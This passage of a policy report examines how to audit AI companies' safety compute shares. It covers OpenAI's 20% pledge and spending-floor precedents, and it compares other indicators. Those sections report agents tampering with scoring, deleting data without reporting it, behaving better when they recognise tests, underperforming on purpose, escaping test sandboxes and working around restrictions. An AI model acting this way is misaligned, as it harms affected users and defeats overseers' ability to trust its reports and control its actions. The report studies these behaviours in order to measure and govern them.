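Dean and Larsen do not consider this basic version robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a company under a real limit would have strong reasons to evade it. Executives could lie, or staff could conspire without their knowledge. A company could also improve its figures without lying outright, by using compute outside its own accounts or labelling capability research too generously. Dean and Larsen recommend that companies state that they do neither. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under significant pressure to cheat.

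In their summary of this result, they do not say what the 6% is a percentage of. The next table applies three possible meanings to their example to show the range of figures an audit might produce. It treats the 4% of other research as safety research.

| Meaning of a 6% error | True safety share of 4% | True capability share of 66% | True capability share of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% of all compute | 0–10% | 60–72% | 14–26% |
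| 6% of research compute | 0–8% | 62–70% | 18–22% |
| 6% of the figure itself | 3.8–4.2% | 62–70% | 19–21% |

The first meaning seems the most natural, because the scheme reports shares of all compute. Under that meaning, an auditor could not tell a company with a 4% safety share from one that did no safety research. A fall in capability research from 66% to 20% would still be obvious, since the ranges around those two figures are 34 percentage points apart. Under the third meaning, even a small safety share would be measurable.

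If the error is six percentage points of all compute, the audit could not reliably tell a company that keeps to a 15% cap from one that uses 20%. It could not enforce a 5% safety floor either, although it could distinguish a company that met a 25% floor from one still at 5%. Anthropic's reported safety share, roughly 4% of all its compute, would also be smaller than the error. However, Dean and Larsen's 6% applies to companies with strong reasons to cheat, and Anthropic published its figure voluntarily, with no floor to meet.

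An audit designed for a safety floor might be much more precise. Auditors would need the company's total compute, but they would only have to examine the projects it claims as safety, whereas enforcing a cap requires searching the whole company for hidden capability research. If they drew 30 of the claimed projects at random, weighted by compute, and judged each one correctly, they could estimate the fraction of claimed compute that was really spent on safety with a margin of error of at most about 18 percentage points. If the company claimed 4% of its total compute as safety, that would be about 0.7 percentage points of the total, which is small enough to tell 4% from zero. But a larger sample will not resolve a disagreement between auditors over whether training from human feedback is safety research.

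### What outsiders can verify

Total compute is the easiest part to check. GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* notes that large-scale AI development is detectable because it often requires thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use a lot of power. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that outsiders can already verify, or will soon be able to verify, how much compute a developer has, where it is and how it is divided between training and inference. They could use human audits, records that are difficult to falsify, or hardware.

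The split between training and inference compute does not show how much went to safety, because safety work uses both. For example, developers use training compute to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests and inference compute to test whether it refuses them.

Another line of research could help with jobs that are missing from a company's log. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a way for a computing cluster's operator to prove to an auditor that it ran no undeclared jobs. The paper does not settle which jobs a rule should allow or whether the declared ones comply, though the records would help auditors investigate this. Such a proof would make Dean and Larsen's total more trustworthy, but it would not show how much of that total was safety research.

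How strong the verification needs to be depends on who might cheat. For rules within the United States, the AI Futures Project thinks auditors working inside companies, backed by government enforcement, should be enough. Software-based proofs could add protection, since a company would probably have to tamper with its own data centres to defeat them. Governments have more ways to cheat than companies, so the group wants stronger, hardware-based checks for international agreements. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* takes a similar view of agreements between countries such as the United States and China. Its author expects that verifying totals, such as a model's training compute or the split between training and inference, will not be enough.

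### Secrecy and cost

To judge what a job was for, someone has to look at its code and results. Under the AI Futures Project's publication rule, companies would release both by default, except for pre-approved items such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask the auditors for further exceptions, but the auditors would make sure the company published any progress in capabilities.

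Strict publication rules could make the research less useful. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that a company might keep its newest code and methods out of safety experiments to prevent leaks, so the results might not apply to its best models. Daniel Tan, who writes about alignment research, suggested in May 2026 that AI companies probably have a store of alignment findings they can never publish because the findings are too closely related to post-training secrets. If Tan is right, a floor that counts only published work would exclude some of the research most relevant to current models.

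The AI Futures Project considers confidential audits competitive with publication. Auditors would check that the work was safety research and estimate how much the company would gain from using any capability insights in its own models. The government would then adjust the floor according to those gains. This would protect trade secrets, but it would bring back the classification problem and require auditors who understood frontier research well enough to estimate its commercial value.

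Audits could also compromise customers' privacy. Transcripts help auditors check a company's claims about customer use, but they may contain private conversations. Where a company has agreed not to keep transcripts, auditors have less to check. Devices that record data moving through a data centre could also expose customers' information. The AI Futures Project suggests using AI auditors, because a company can shut them down and wipe their memories after an inspection.

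Logging may add little to the records companies already keep, but judging thousands of research projects takes skilled people. METR had about 11 weeks to assess Anthropic, whereas an auditor checking fortnightly reports would have much less time for each one. Companies and auditors would probably have to automate most of the classification and have people check a sample and decide disputed cases.

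### A pilot audit

Anthropic may be willing to host a trial. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) reports that the principles for AI legislation in Amodei's second essay on pacing include auditing and embedded evaluators with employee-like access.

A pilot could cover one company's logs for a month. Two teams of auditors would separately classify the same 300 projects without seeing the company's labels, once under Westover and Sheffield's definition and once under a broader one that counts dual-purpose work as safety. Comparing the teams' classifications would show whether experts actually agree, and the change in results from one definition to the other would show how much of the company's research is dual-purpose, which Anthropic's 6% figure does not measure.

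The auditors would also need to measure how much they miss. With the board's permission, a few engineers could mislabel a known amount of compute and leave some jobs out of the log. The company could then report the amount the auditors failed to find as a percentage of all compute, which would give a measured error rate to compare with Dean and Larsen's 6%.

Honest companies will also have discrepancies in their records. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* recommends testing a verification system to identify its typical false alarms before relying on it. The two sides should agree on a procedure for disclosing more information until they can tell whether a discrepancy came from a technical error or malice. In the pilot, this would mean running the audit on ordinary work first and deciding in advance who could see the code behind a suspicious job.

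The company and the auditors should record the hours they spend, including the time researchers lose answering questions. If the two teams' estimates of safety's share of all compute were within one percentage point of each other, and they found nearly all the planted jobs in a reasonable number of hours, regulators could enforce a 5% floor. If the estimates differed by five points, regulators could still use audits to detect a large shift of compute out of capability research, but whether a company met the floor would depend on which team counted.

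## What happens when a spending share becomes a promise or a rule

The best-known promise to spend a share of compute on safety is OpenAI's, made before anyone had agreed how to count that share. In July 2023, OpenAI formed a Superalignment team to work out how to make AI systems much smarter than people follow human intentions, a problem it hoped to solve within four years.

### OpenAI's 20%

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) contains two versions of the pledge. In the opening lines, OpenAI announced a new team and said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment. It called the new team its main bet in basic research but expected many teams to contribute. It also said the team's work was in addition to its existing work on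 the safety of current models such as ChatGPT.

Descriptions of the pledge soon left out the words "secured to date". Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The South China Morning Post described the pledge as 20% of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which seems to include future chips. Because OpenAI's compute was growing fast, a fifth of what it had secured by July 2023 was a much smaller promise.

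Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company disbanded the Superalignment team of about 25 people. Kahn spoke to six people familiar with the team's work and reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Fortune, 2024) that the team had never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI set each team's compute budget every quarter, and researchers could request extra chips in between, but Kahn's sources said executives routinely refused the Superalignment team's requests. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

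Most of the sources thought the shortage had worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive and Altman soon returned, though one said the shortage had existed from the start. The sources told Kahn that, without Sutskever, nobody on the team had enough influence to get more compute. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team's share was about 1–2%, on the oldest hardware.

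In July 2024, five U.S. senators wrote to Altman asking whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources" to AI safety research. They left out the pledge's qualifier, "secured to date", and asked for the actual percentage only if the answer was no.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied to the senators that the company would keep its promise of 20% for safety over several years, NDTV reported. In his letter, Kwon limited the promise to compute that OpenAI "had secured" and wrote that the promise had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team. On 1 August, Altman similarly promised at least 20% of "the computing resources" to "safety efforts across the entire company", in a post that LatestLY reproduces.

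### The definitions OpenAI left out

OpenAI's original announcement partly supports its defence. OpenAI promised the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment and expected many teams to work on it, so compute that another team used to study that problem would have counted. But the announcement does not support extending the promise to all safety work, since OpenAI had described its work on current models as separate.

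| What OpenAI left unclear | Stricter reading | Looser reading |
|---|---|---|
| The total | All compute over the four years | Compute secured by July 2023 |
| The timing | 20% every year | 20% by the end of the fourth year |
| The recipient | The Superalignment team | Any team in the company |
| The purpose | Superintelligence alignment | Any safety work |

One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20%. The figure could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth.

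To compare these readings, suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute a year by July 2023. OpenAI disbanded the team after about ten months.

| Reading | Due after ten months | Due after four years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 17 units | 80 units |
| 5% a year | 4 units | 20 units |
| 1–2% a year for three years, then the rest | 1–2 units | 20 units |

If the New Yorker's figure of 1–2% refers to the same total, the team received 1 to 2 units. That would break the promise under the first two readings but not under the third, which gives OpenAI until July 2027 to provide the other 14 to 17 units.

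That would be easy by now. If OpenAI's compute has tripled every year, roughly as its spending has recently, its total reached 2,700 units a year by July 2026, and 17 units would be about 0.6% of that. If any safety work counts, OpenAI's new monitoring system could use that much by itself. Its overhead is about 20%, so it would use 17 units in a year if the work it monitors took just over 3% of the company's compute. OpenAI could therefore keep the loosest version of its promise without doing any research on superintelligence, even though the team it announced alongside the promise was short of compute.

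### Health insurers and the 80% rule

A law can settle many of these definitions and still have unexpected effects. Since 2011, US health insurers have had to spend on medical claims at least 80% of the premiums they collect from individuals and small employers, and 85% of those from large employers. An insurer that falls short must refund the difference to its customers, so one that collects $100 under the 80% rule and spends $79 on claims owes them $1.

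In *Regulating Markups in U.S. Health Insurance*, Cicala, Lieber and Marone (2018) used insurers' records from 2005 to 2013 to test whether the law lowered premiums, as intended. They compared insurers that had averaged below the minimum share in the five years before the rule with insurers that had averaged at or above it. If both groups would otherwise have followed their earlier trends, a sudden gap between them after 2010 would be the effect of the rule.

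In the market for individuals, insurers that had been below the threshold raised the share they spent on claims by about seven percentage points relative to other insurers, close to their average shortfall of eight points. They did this mainly by paying out more. Their claims per customer were about 7% higher on average than the researchers would otherwise have expected, and 11% higher by 2013. Premiums may have dipped at first, but they did not stay lower.

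The refund rule helps explain why. Suppose an insurer collects $100 in premiums and pays $72 in claims. It has to refund $8, which leaves $20 for administration and profit. If claims rise to $80, it refunds nothing and still has $20. The insurer therefore gains nothing by keeping claims below $80, and negotiating with hospitals and checking bills costs it money. Cicala and colleagues found signs that the affected insurers cut administrative spending, which fits this explanation, but they had only one year of earlier data on those costs.

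Some of the extra spending may have helped patients. Marone told the American Economic Association that it probably reduced some customers' out-of-pocket costs. The insurers' data did not show how much of the extra spending came from better coverage and how much from higher prices.

Relabelling played only a small part. Insurers could count spending on programmes to improve the quality of care as claims, but this came to about 1% of premiums, and a sudden jump would have looked suspicious. Medical claims are also fairly easy to check, because most are payments to an outside doctor or hospital for treating a particular patient.

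The 80% minimum did not become a maximum either. Zhao cites official figures showing that the average share in the individual market rose from 84.1% in 2011 to 92.9% in 2016. Other major insurance reforms took effect in 2014, so the rule was probably not the only cause of the increase.

### India's 2%

India's rule is closer to a safety floor because it makes companies spend on something other than their main business. The Companies Act of 2013 requires firms above a certain size to spend 2% of their average profit over the previous three years on social causes, such as education, health and the environment. When the rule took effect in 2014, a firm could spend less if it explained why. According to *The Political Economy of India’s Corporate Social Responsibility Reforms*, the penalties for non-compliance later increased.

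Dharmapala and Khanna (2016), in *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility*, collected spending figures for 55 of India's 100 largest listed firms, covering the year before the rule took effect and the first year it was in force.

| | 45 firms below 2% before the rule | 10 firms at or above 2% before the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of profit, before | 0.8% | 2.7% |
| Average share of profit, after | 1.5% | 2.2% |
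| Total spending, before | 14.1 billion rupees | 16.4 billion rupees |
| Total spending, after | 22.6 billion rupees | 13.0 billion rupees |

Spending by all 55 firms rose by about a sixth, to 35.6 billion rupees (roughly $550 million). But cuts by the ten firms that had been most generous offset 40% of the increase from the others. After the rule took effect, many firms spent almost exactly 2%.

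The sample is small, and the rule applied to all these firms, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. High spenders might have cut back and low spenders might have caught up even without the rule. Dharmapala and Khanna doubt that this explains the pattern, because firms that had spent between 1% and 2% also increased their spending, although they were already at or above the typical level. It would not explain the cluster at 2% either.

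They suggest that generous firms had been giving partly to stand out. Customers can see the difference between a firm that gives 4% and competitors that give nothing. Once those competitors have to give 2%, the generous firm might have to give 8% to stand out as clearly, and it may decide that this isn't worth the money. Or managers may simply have taken the figure in the law as the right amount.

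*Does a Government Mandate Crowd Out Voluntary Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Rajgopal and Tantri, 2023) also found that firms that had given voluntarily cut their spending after the rule. An earlier version of the research put the fall at 67%, according to Columbia Business School. In another Columbia Business School article, an executive said that boards had stopped discussing what their companies did and now asked "does it count as CSR" (corporate social responsibility).

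The gains came from firms that had done little or nothing. In a larger sample of nearly 4,000 firms, Dharmapala and Khanna found that the rule raised the proportion of affected firms reporting any social spending by about 33 percentage points. Many firms did not have to report this spending before the rule, so some of the increase may be better reporting. The proportion that advertised fell, which suggests that some firms paid for their social projects with money they would otherwise have spent on advertising.

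Requiring an explanation put only weak pressure on firms. Of 53 large firms with usable data, about a third spent the full 2% in the first year. Nearly all the rest gave explanations, which were generally short and often unconvincing. Some said that the rule was new or that they had not had time to find worthy causes.

### Which effects would carry over to AI

Relabelling would probably be a bigger problem for safety compute than it was for health insurance. Safety research usually has no outside payee, and a company short of its minimum could relabel a dual-purpose project it already planned to run. OpenAI's shift from superintelligence alignment to safety efforts across the company had a similar effect, because it let more work count without requiring the company to do more. Auditors could limit relabelling where they agree on what counts.

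If they succeeded, padding would become more tempting. A company that was sure to miss its target could repeat tests it didn't need, run inefficient code or start a large experiment in the last week of the quarter. Like the insurer with $72 in claims, it would have no reason to make its safety work more efficient. Padding would do little for safety research, but it would take chips away from capability research, so someone who wants a floor mainly for pacing might accept some waste.

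Companies that spend more than a required minimum might also cut back to it, as some Indian firms seem to have done. The risk is greatest where a company outspends its rivals to build a reputation for safety, and smaller for work that customers demand, such as some monitoring. Insurers that spent well above the 80% legal minimum did not cut back to it, perhaps because they still had to compete for customers or pay for expensive patients.

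A minimum that becomes a ceiling matters more in AI because so few companies dominate the industry. Suppose a company with 1,000 units of research compute cuts its safety share from 6% to a new legal minimum of 5%, losing 10 units of safety compute. A smaller company with 200 units that raises its share from 1% to 5% adds only 8. Total safety compute falls by 2 units, even though both companies comply.

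The main reason to expect some benefit from a floor is that low spenders would really increase their spending. In India, low spenders did so within a year under a fairly weak rule. With the proposed minimum of one third, few companies would be far enough above the floor to cut back to it, but companies would be under much more pressure to relabel other work as safety and pad their totals.

These comparisons have limits. Premiums and profits appear in audited accounts, whereas AI companies would have to build new systems to classify their research compute. Indian firms could meet their target by donating to a charity, but an AI company needs researchers who can use the compute, and training or hiring them may take longer than reserving it.

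More fundamentally, neither study measured what the spending was supposed to achieve. Cicala and colleagues did not test whether patients became healthier, and Dharmapala and Khanna did not test whether schools or clinics improved. Their results are good evidence of how companies adjust to a required share, but they don't show that the extra spending did any good. *Beyond disclosure* warns that unwilling firms could follow the letter of India's law by sending money through opaque channels that ultimately benefit their own managers or shareholders.

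### What the number achieved

OpenAI's pledge helped outsiders see that something had gone wrong, though it did not get the Superalignment team its compute. Kahn could ask his sources whether the team had received 20%, and the senators could cite the figure when they wrote to Altman. When Altman described the promise as covering the whole company, readers on X attached a correction that quoted the original purpose and linked to the announcement and Kahn's article. A rating preserved in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2024) shows that the correction was up the day he posted.

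If OpenAI had promised only to "invest heavily in safety", 1–2% of its compute might have passed as heavy investment. Leike could still have complained, but OpenAI could have replied that every team wants more chips. Because the promise included a number, the company had to defend how it interpreted it.

But the number was not enough by itself. The public learned about the shortfall from insiders, who spoke anonymously for fear of losing their jobs or their shares in the company. That was too late to help the team, which no longer existed. Regular reports would have been more dependable, and could have revealed the problem while Leike and Sutskever were still there to argue for more compute.

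Other companies may also decide it is safer not to name a figure. OpenAI received more criticism for missing its 20% commitment than companies that never made one. Asking all frontier companies for the same kind of commitment at once would reduce the penalty for going first.

### Drafting a better commitment

A company could avoid most of OpenAI's disputes with a few more sentences. A useful commitment would state:

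- which work counts, including how to treat monitoring and research that also improves capabilities, and whether existing safety work counts towards the total;
- what the percentage is a share of, and whether that total grows with the company;
- the unit of compute, with a conversion for older chips;
- the minimum for each quarter, so that the company cannot leave most of it to the last year;
- which teams receive the compute, who can refuse their requests, and what happens to their share if the company closes a team;
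- when the company will publish the actual figures, and who will check them;
- what the company must do if it falls short, and how it can change the commitment.

When compute is growing quickly, a minimum share based on an average of past years will be too low. India's use of average profit over the previous three years works reasonably well for firms whose profits rise and fall. But if an AI company used 100, 400 and 1,600 units of compute in the last three years and uses 6,400 this year, the three-year average is only 700. A 5% minimum would then be 35 units, or about 0.5% of what the company uses now. Basing the share on the same quarter's compute would avoid this problem.

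The figures should also cover what the company did, not what it planned. Before the federal rule, 29 US states had some kind of minimum spending share for health insurers. Cicala and colleagues report that officials often relied on insurers' forecasts when approving premiums and did not enforce the minimum against actual results. Even in states with a minimum of at least 75% for individual insurance, plans that missed it provided more than 40% of coverage in 2010.

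A refund rule could be adapted for compute. If a company missed its minimum, it could give the missing chip-hours to outside safety researchers in the next quarter, so that it would not benefit from the shortfall. It could also give them chip-hours when it ran out of useful safety projects of its own, which would weaken the incentive to pad its share with less useful work. To discourage companies from doing only the minimum, the commitment could require any company that cuts its share to publish the old and new figures with specific reasons, even if the new share is above the minimum.

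For a hypothetical 5% commitment, the main clause might read:

*In every quarter, we will use at least 5% of that quarter's research compute, measured in H100-equivalent hours, for research whose main purpose is to make future AI systems safe. Customer monitoring and safety training for released models do not count. We will publish the audited figure within 30 days and give any shortfall to outside safety researchers in the following quarter.*

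People would still argue over what counts as "main purpose", and the company would need a longer list of examples. But if OpenAI had made its 20% pledge in this form in July 2023, the first audited figure would have been due by the end of October, almost seven months before it disbanded the team.

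## Do other indicators do better?

Even under a well-drafted commitment, the safety share would measure effort rather than danger. Regulators could watch other indicators instead of it or alongside it. A good indicator rises and falls with risk, is easy for outsiders to check, is hard to manipulate, and gives warning before anyone gets hurt. No indicator now available does well on all four.

### How often agents cheat

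The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists how often 20 models cheat when they work as agents. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and that Gray Swan repeats every variant five times. A run counts as cheating if the agent tampers with the scoring, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

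| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0–19.5% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Cheating rates differ widely between models, but the estimates are imprecise. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The test easily distinguishes a model that cheats 4% of the time from one that cheats half the time, but it can't reliably rank the best models.

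Models from the same company also differ widely. Cheating rates for Google's models run from 8.0% to 62.8%, and Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Claude Opus 5.5. A company-wide safety share is a single number for all its models, so a customer or regulator cannot use it to work out which of them to worry about.

A low cheating rate does not mean a model is safe in other ways. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the most resistant to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. A regulator who used only the cheating rate would miss this resistance.

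Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they stay out of training data. This makes the results harder to game, but it also means outsiders cannot inspect the questions. The company pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

### Who counts, and what they count

Cheating rates have the same problem with denominators as safety shares. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks, had all 1,518 attempts audited, and found that models had cheated in 37.1% of their passes when nobody told them not to. In earlier audits of similar tests, the US standards agency, NIST, found cheating in 0.3% of logs, and another study found it in 3.4% of successful attempts.

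Part of the gap comes from whether each audit reported cheating as a share of passes or of all attempts. Kouremetis's models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but 26.1% of the time without cheating. In 1,000 attempts, that would be 415 passes, including 154 that involved cheating, which is 37% of the passes but 15% of the attempts. The audits also used different methods and models, so the denominator can't explain the whole difference.

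Measured cheating also depends on the instructions. Kouremetis's measure of how readily models cheated fell from 33.0% to 8.5% with the strictest warning against cheating, although four models cheated more when warned. A company could therefore lower its published cheating rate by choosing the most favourable prompt, without changing the model.

The UK AI Security Institute uses a narrower definition of cheating in its July 2026 tests: a model cheats if it goes outside the scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly forbid. An automated monitor reads the full record of the model's reasoning and actions. Because the monitor may miss some cases, the institute treats the results as lower bounds.

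*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, an article in The Next Web, reports that all five models tested cheated. When testers asked afterwards, the models acknowledged it less than half the time. Asking a model whether it behaved well is therefore a poor substitute for examining what it did.

### Tests that models recognise or outgrow

A model that can tell when someone is testing it may behave better in tests than in ordinary use. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. In 2025, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*) asked models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for people. Models have become much more capable since then.

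A model's ability to recognise tests distorts its measured rate of cheating only if it behaves differently when it recognises one, but the distortion could be large. Suppose a model cheats in 4% of ordinary tasks, recognises 80% of test runs, and never cheats in those. Its measured rate would be 0.8%, a fifth of the true rate. A company could cause this unintentionally, because training that penalises cheating in test-like settings may teach a model to recognise those settings.

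In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute reported that models could sometimes deliberately underperform on tests when told to. It had no evidence that they did so on their own. Testers can reduce the problem by making tests look more like real work, or by checking a sample of real work against the test results.

Tests also become less useful once every leading model scores close to perfect, because further improvement or decline barely shows. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the length of tasks, mostly in software, that models can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks. At that doubling rate, a test made of tasks four times as long as today's models can manage would be half solved in about seven months.

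Capability measures can at least show early which models need more careful testing. Kaplan writes that, before reinforcement learning begins, researchers can use pretraining loss to forecast how strong a model will be. Such a forecast would give a regulator time to prepare.

### When a safety score measures capability

Some safety tests mostly measure general capability. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues used general ability tests to give each of dozens of models a single capability score, then compared those scores with the models' results on safety tests. Many of the safety scores correlated closely with capability and with training compute. A company could therefore train a bigger model and present its higher safety scores as progress in safety, a practice the researchers named safetywashing.

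A safety score that correlates highly with capability can still be accurate. If more capable models make fewer dangerous mistakes, their users benefit. But the score then provides little evidence about safety work, because it would have improved without that work. It also can't be used to detect dangers that grow with capability.

One way to correct for this is to compare each model with others of similar ability. Suppose a company's old model cheats 12% of the time and its new model 8%. If other models as capable as the old one typically cheat 12% of the time, and those as capable as the new one typically cheat 6% of the time, the company has fallen behind even though its own rate improved.

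More recent results suggest that some safety tests reflect capability more than others. The seven models with the lowest cheating rates in Gray Swan's results all come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which also make the most capable models, so capability may explain part of their lead. But the models rank in a different order on prompt injection, which capability cannot explain. The UK AI Security Institute also found that the strength of a model's safeguards depended little on its capability.

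### The effort needed to break a safeguard

That institute measures safeguards by the time experts need to defeat them. For some kinds of malicious request, that time differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart. The institute also found weaknesses in every system it tested, so a regulator learns more from how long a safeguard holds than from whether it can fail.

The effort experts need to defeat a safeguard is harder to fake than a spending figure because the testers are trying to succeed. It also relates directly to risk, since a safeguard that takes days to defeat will stop more people than one that takes minutes. But the result depends on who the testers are and what they already know, and the same safeguard can suddenly become much weaker when someone publishes a better attack.

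Gray Swan instead reports the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. For help with chemical weapons, it is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Such figures look small, but attackers can keep trying. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be:

chance of success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

After 50 attempts, that is about 51% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 95% for Gemini 4 Neon. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker learns from failures and a company may close the account. Faisal reports that the safeguards weakened under sustained pressure.

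The cost of undoing safety training covers a different danger, that someone downloads or steals a model and fine-tunes it. Anyone can measure this cost for an open-weight model. For a closed model, testers need the developer's permission, and the result matters mainly if the model leaks or the developer lets customers fine-tune it.

### Counting incidents

Incidents are the most direct evidence that something has gone wrong, but the number recorded depends on how hard people look for them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Faisal reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and that OpenAI confirmed its involvement five days later.

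OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to investigate its own tests, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains. The company ran automated monitors over records of recent evaluations to look for similar escapes. It published incident reports on 30 July and 9 September, then a third in October, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The October report describes models submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around a restriction to reach data behind a fee. Some of the cases involved US government websites. Anthropic says the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

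A simple count of incidents would make Anthropic look worse after this search than before it, and worse than a rival that never searched. Any rule that rewards low counts would give companies a reason not to search. A regulator could instead require every company to run the same monitor over the same share of its records, and penalise companies more heavily for incidents they hid than for those they reported.

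Outsiders can also collect reports of incidents. oracore.dev's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* describes a study of more than 180,000 conversations that people shared on X between October 2025 and March 2026. The researchers found 698 credible cases of scheming or related behaviour, and a fivefold rise over the six months. No company can edit this evidence before publication. But people share odd conversations more often than ordinary ones, and the number of users and agents grew during the period, so the rate per task may have risen by much less.

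Near misses can give earlier warning than serious incidents, which are counted only after people have been harmed. A blocked attempt to delete a customer's records harms nobody, but a rise in such attempts per million tasks would be a good reason to investigate before one succeeds.

### How well people oversee the agents

Companies already collect near misses when they monitor their own agents. IT之家 reports that Anthropic examined more than a billion decisions by its agents in August 2026, and that its real-time monitoring blocked roughly one in 47,000 of them, or more than 20,000 that month. Another system, which reviews finished work, flagged between one and two in every thousand agent activities for further examination.

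The share of agents' actions that a monitor blocks is hard to interpret alone. If it doubled, the agents might be behaving worse, the monitor might have improved, or staff might have given the agents riskier work. Planting known bad actions would help separate these explanations. If the monitor caught 90% of them both before and after the increase, the doubling would suggest that the agents were behaving worse or doing riskier work.

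According to the same disclosure, the share of research that Claude leads rose from less than 1% in February to about 26% in August. A change that large is a much earlier signal than an accident. Anthropic sorted about 15,000 research tasks into categories and had Claude judge how far AI had automated each one. A company that relies on its own model for these judgments needs someone else to check a sample of them.

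Chan and colleagues suggest looking at the gap between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. If agents produce twice as much code and reviewers have the same number of hours, the gap grows unless the code becomes more reliable or the review tools improve. Several of their proposed metrics cover one side of this gap or the other:

- the high-stakes decisions in which a company uses AI;
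- how researchers divide their time, including time spent on review;
- the permissions that AI systems have;
- defects that reviewers missed and someone later found;
- attempts by AI systems to subvert the people overseeing them.

They consider the first three the easiest to start with and the search for missed defects the most demanding. That search may also be the most informative, because it tests whether reviewers catch errors, whereas a record of their hours shows only that they were present. Headcounts and staff surveys are easier to collect but also easier to manipulate, since a company can quickly raise its safety headcount by changing engineers' job titles.

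Chan and colleagues also write that no single metric tracks automation or its effects perfectly. In their example of combining metrics, a company that used AI for more high-stakes decisions could raise significant concerns if observed defects in the AI's work also increased. Either change alone might have an innocent explanation.

Oversight can also look sound on paper while a safeguard is off. Over 11 months, Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors without its bioweapon classifiers, according to Constantin's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The company disclosed this in its August risk report and downgraded a verdict it had reached in February. Finding the gap required checking where the classifiers were running, because neither their existence nor the compute they used on customers' conversations would have revealed it.

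### Published research and outside grades

Anyone can count a company's publications. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, then had an AI model judge from each title whether the publication concerned safety. Safety's share of publications was rising at OpenAI and clearly falling at Anthropic.

Finke warns that the link between this figure and companies' real priorities is doubtful. A reader pointed out that Anthropic publishes many of its safety articles on a separate site, which the count missed. Another noted that companies rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable, so safety looks like a larger part of their work than it is. DeepMind also publishes much science unrelated to language models, which has the opposite effect.

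Imagine a company with 100 research projects, of which 10 concern safety. If it publishes 8 of those and 12 of the other 90, safety makes up 40% of its publications but only 10% of its projects. If it then publishes 20 more product articles, safety's share of publications falls to 20% with no change in the research. A company could also inflate that share by splitting one long safety paper into five short ones.

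Finke recommends the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index as a much better comparison. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asks a panel of experts to grade companies on many indicators, from test results to governance. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+, in the December 2025 edition. No company scored above a D for existential safety, which covers preparation for AI that people might lose control of.

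A panel can notice problems that a formula would miss, and a letter grade is easy for the public to understand. But the overall grade depends on how the panel weighs quite different areas. A company could raise its overall grade by publishing a better policy even if its models behaved no better, so a regulator would learn more from the grades for each area.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a developer's structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. It starts with a main claim, such as "this model will not give a novice serious help with a biological weapon". The developer then breaks this into smaller claims, such as that the model refuses most requests for such help, that classifiers catch most of the rest, and that nobody can steal the model. Each smaller claim needs its own evidence, and reviewers can challenge any of them.

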